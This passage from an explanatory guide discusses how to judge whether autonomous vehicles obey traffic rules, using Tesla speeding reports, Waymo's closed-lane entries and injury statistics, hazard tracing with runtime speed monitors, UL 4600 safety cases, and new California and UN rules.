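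If the videos are genuine, they show that the cars can speed in a school zone, but not how often they do. If 1,000 cars each drove through two active school zones a day, they would have 40,000 encounters in 20 school days, and three violations would be a rate of about 1 in 13,000. If most violations go unfilmed, the true rate could be hundreds of times higher. Tesla could find the rate from its logs, but it would have to compare the cars' speeds with the zones' official hours and limits, because a car that didn't recognise an active zone will have logged nothing unusual.

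A road test in Belgium came closer to measuring a rate. A road-safety group drove a car around Brussels using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a human driver must supervise. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported in September that the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. The group also found that the system often misread speed limits, according to a Claims Journal headline.

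Testers who visit a set of zones and record the result in each can calculate a violation rate as well as a count. Violations in most zones are also far too frequent to blame on a few unlucky drives. However, the result applies only to those zones and that version of the software, not to Tesla's driverless cars, which may use different software and settings. It also doesn't measure how often a supervising driver would have slowed the car down.

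The repair depends on the cause. A car that misreads a 30 km/h sign as 50 has the same problem as the yard vehicle with the wrong limit loaded, and a monitor that uses the same reading will not detect the violation. If the car reads the sign correctly and drives faster anyway, the problem is in its settings or its ranking of rules, and a simple speed monitor would detect the speeding.

Waymo's best-known safety evidence instead compares crashes involving its driverless cars with those involving human drivers. Potter reports that the company claims its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries and 95 per cent fewer serious ones.

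A measure based on injuries counts what people ultimately care about. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how well the human drivers' roads and conditions match those of its cars, but only a very large mismatch could account for an 82 per cent difference. The comparison is strong evidence that the cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have.

A fleet's overall crash count can still hide a specific fault. If a fleet has about 20 injury crashes a month, chance alone will often move that number up or down by four or five, so one extra crash in a construction zone wouldn't stand out. Deaths are even rarer, so comparing death rates reliably takes far more driving. At the rate for American drivers, about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths in 250 million miles.

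| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's entries into closed lanes | A fault persisted after several attempts to fix it | The rate, without the number of closures met |
| The petition about Tesla's robotaxis | Speeding in school zones is possible, if the videos are genuine | How often it happens |
| The Belgian test | Speeding was common in the zones tested | How Tesla's driverless cars behave, or how often anyone would be hurt |
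| Waymo's injury comparison | Fewer injuries per mile than human drivers | Whether the cars keep any particular rule |

Waymo's low injury rate is therefore compatible with its vehicles having entered closed lanes. A company does not answer a question about construction workers' safety by citing its overall crash rate.

### Tracing a hazard from start to finish

An assessor who has to judge a whole system can take one hazard at a time and follow it through every stage of the work. For speeding in the yard, the trail might look like this:

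| Stage | The yard vehicle | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | It exceeds 5 m/s where people walk | A hazard list that someone who works in the yard has checked |
| Invariant | Speed in any direction never exceeds 5 m/s in the loading area | The exact formula and the source of each number |
| Monitor | A separate unit checks the higher of the wheel and radar readings | A list of every part it shares with the driving program |
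| Response | The emergency brakes come on at 4.3 m/s | Measurements of the longest delay and the weakest braking |
| Test | The wheel reading sticks at 3 m/s just before the vehicle enters the area | A log of the true speed and the moment of the trip |
| Service record | Violations per 1,000 visits to the loading area, for each software version | The vehicle's logs and the loaders' own reports |

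A gap at any stage undermines the later ones. For instance, if nobody measured the braking delay, the 4.3 m/s is a guess, and a test on dry ground may still pass.

The assessor should also pick a violation from the service record and check whether its hazard is on the list. If the hazard isn't there, the original search missed it and may have missed similar ones. If it is there, a later stage failed, and the assessor can find out which.

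Waymo's June report covers only part of such a trail. It names the hazard, the causes and the new response. It doesn't give the speed a car slows to in a suspected construction zone, the tests the new software passed, or the number of closures cars handled correctly. Waymo may have all of this, and a recall report isn't a full safety assessment. But readers could not have judged from the report alone whether the fix would work.

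### How to argue that a system is safe

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. For speeding in the yard, the top claim might be "the vehicle does not hit people in the loading area because of its speed", with these claims beneath it:

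1. At 5 m/s or less, the vehicle stops before it reaches a person whom its sensors have just detected. The evidence is a set of braking and detection tests.
2. The monitor keeps the vehicle at or below 5 m/s. The evidence is the trip-point calculation and the fault-injection tests.
3. The monitor still works when the driving program or the wheel sensor fails. The evidence is the wiring diagram and tests with each part disabled.
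4. Nothing in the service record contradicts the other claims. The evidence is the log.

Assessors then look for flaws in the argument. The first claim fails on wet ground, where the vehicle needs 7.8 m to stop but its sensors detect a person at 4.7 m. The developer has to lower the speed limit in the wet, keep the vehicle indoors when it rains, or find another solution. Until then, the top claim is unsupported, however good the evidence for the other three claims.

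The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023. Philip Koopman was its principal author. It requires developers to argue that the whole system is safe, including its sensors, machine learning, maintenance, remote staff and interactions with other road users. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers generally have to address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. Someone independent of the developers must assess the safety case. Work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can form part of the evidence.

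UL 4600 requires companies to keep checking their safety argument after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement to a claim and gives it a threshold. For a robotaxi, one might be "cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they meet". If the measured rate is higher, the claim is false, and the company has to fix either the car or the argument. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk.

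This is the most useful part of the standard for finding violations, because it requires the company to decide in advance what would prove it wrong. But even a threshold of 1 in 10 would meet this requirement, so assessors have to ask how the company chose the number.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service history was safe. A robotaxi company with a very good crash record could easily make the same mistake by assuming that its vehicles are safe in construction zones.

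### What regulators require

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must now submit a structured safety case that covers hardware, software and operations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before they can apply to offer a commercial service, they must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one, or 500,000 in each phase for heavy vehicles. Some provisions took effect at once, and the DMV is phasing in others.

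The mileage is a minimum, and it is weak evidence that a car follows any particular rule. If a car meets a closed lane once every 1,000 miles, it will meet about 50 in 50,000 miles. A clean record would show only that the car enters fewer than about 1 in 17 of the closed lanes it meets. The rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

The rules now also require companies to report data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, as well as collisions. These measures are useful, but a car that drove smoothly through a construction zone could break the rule without appearing in any of them, because it would not have failed, stopped or braked hard.

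Police can now issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation. These notices give regulators a count of violations that doesn't depend on the car's own software, but it includes only those that an officer sees.

Two further provisions address problems from the San Francisco power cut, such as long waits on Waymo's hotline. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, locations and speeds, or the weather it drives in, without withdrawing the permit. The November freeway order was one such restriction, and Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets.

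The United Nations regulation that governments adopted in June 2026 takes a broadly similar approach. A manufacturer must show that it manages safety properly throughout the company, present a safety case, let the authorities test the vehicle, and monitor its vehicles in service and report what it finds. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The regulation is unlikely to take effect before January 2027, because regulations under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries.

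The United States doesn't belong to that agreement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. Claims Journal reports that the agency is investigating the process and data Tesla used to certify the Cybercab. A car on an American road may therefore have had no independent assessment unless its state or its manufacturer asked for one.

### Questions that expose a missing step

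- Which hazards can arise while every program is running normally, and who looked for them?
- What exact number decides whether the vehicle has broken each rule, and where did the number come from?
- Which sensors, maps, processors and power supplies does the monitor share with the system it checks?
- What is the longest possible delay before the brakes take hold, and how did engineers measure it?
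- Where does the vehicle end up after it responds, and is it safe to stay there?
- Which faults did testers inject, and did the monitor trip in time for each?
- How many encounters has the current software had, how many were truly separate, and how many ended in a violation?
- Who would notice a violation that the vehicle itself missed?
- What result would make the company take its vehicles off the road?
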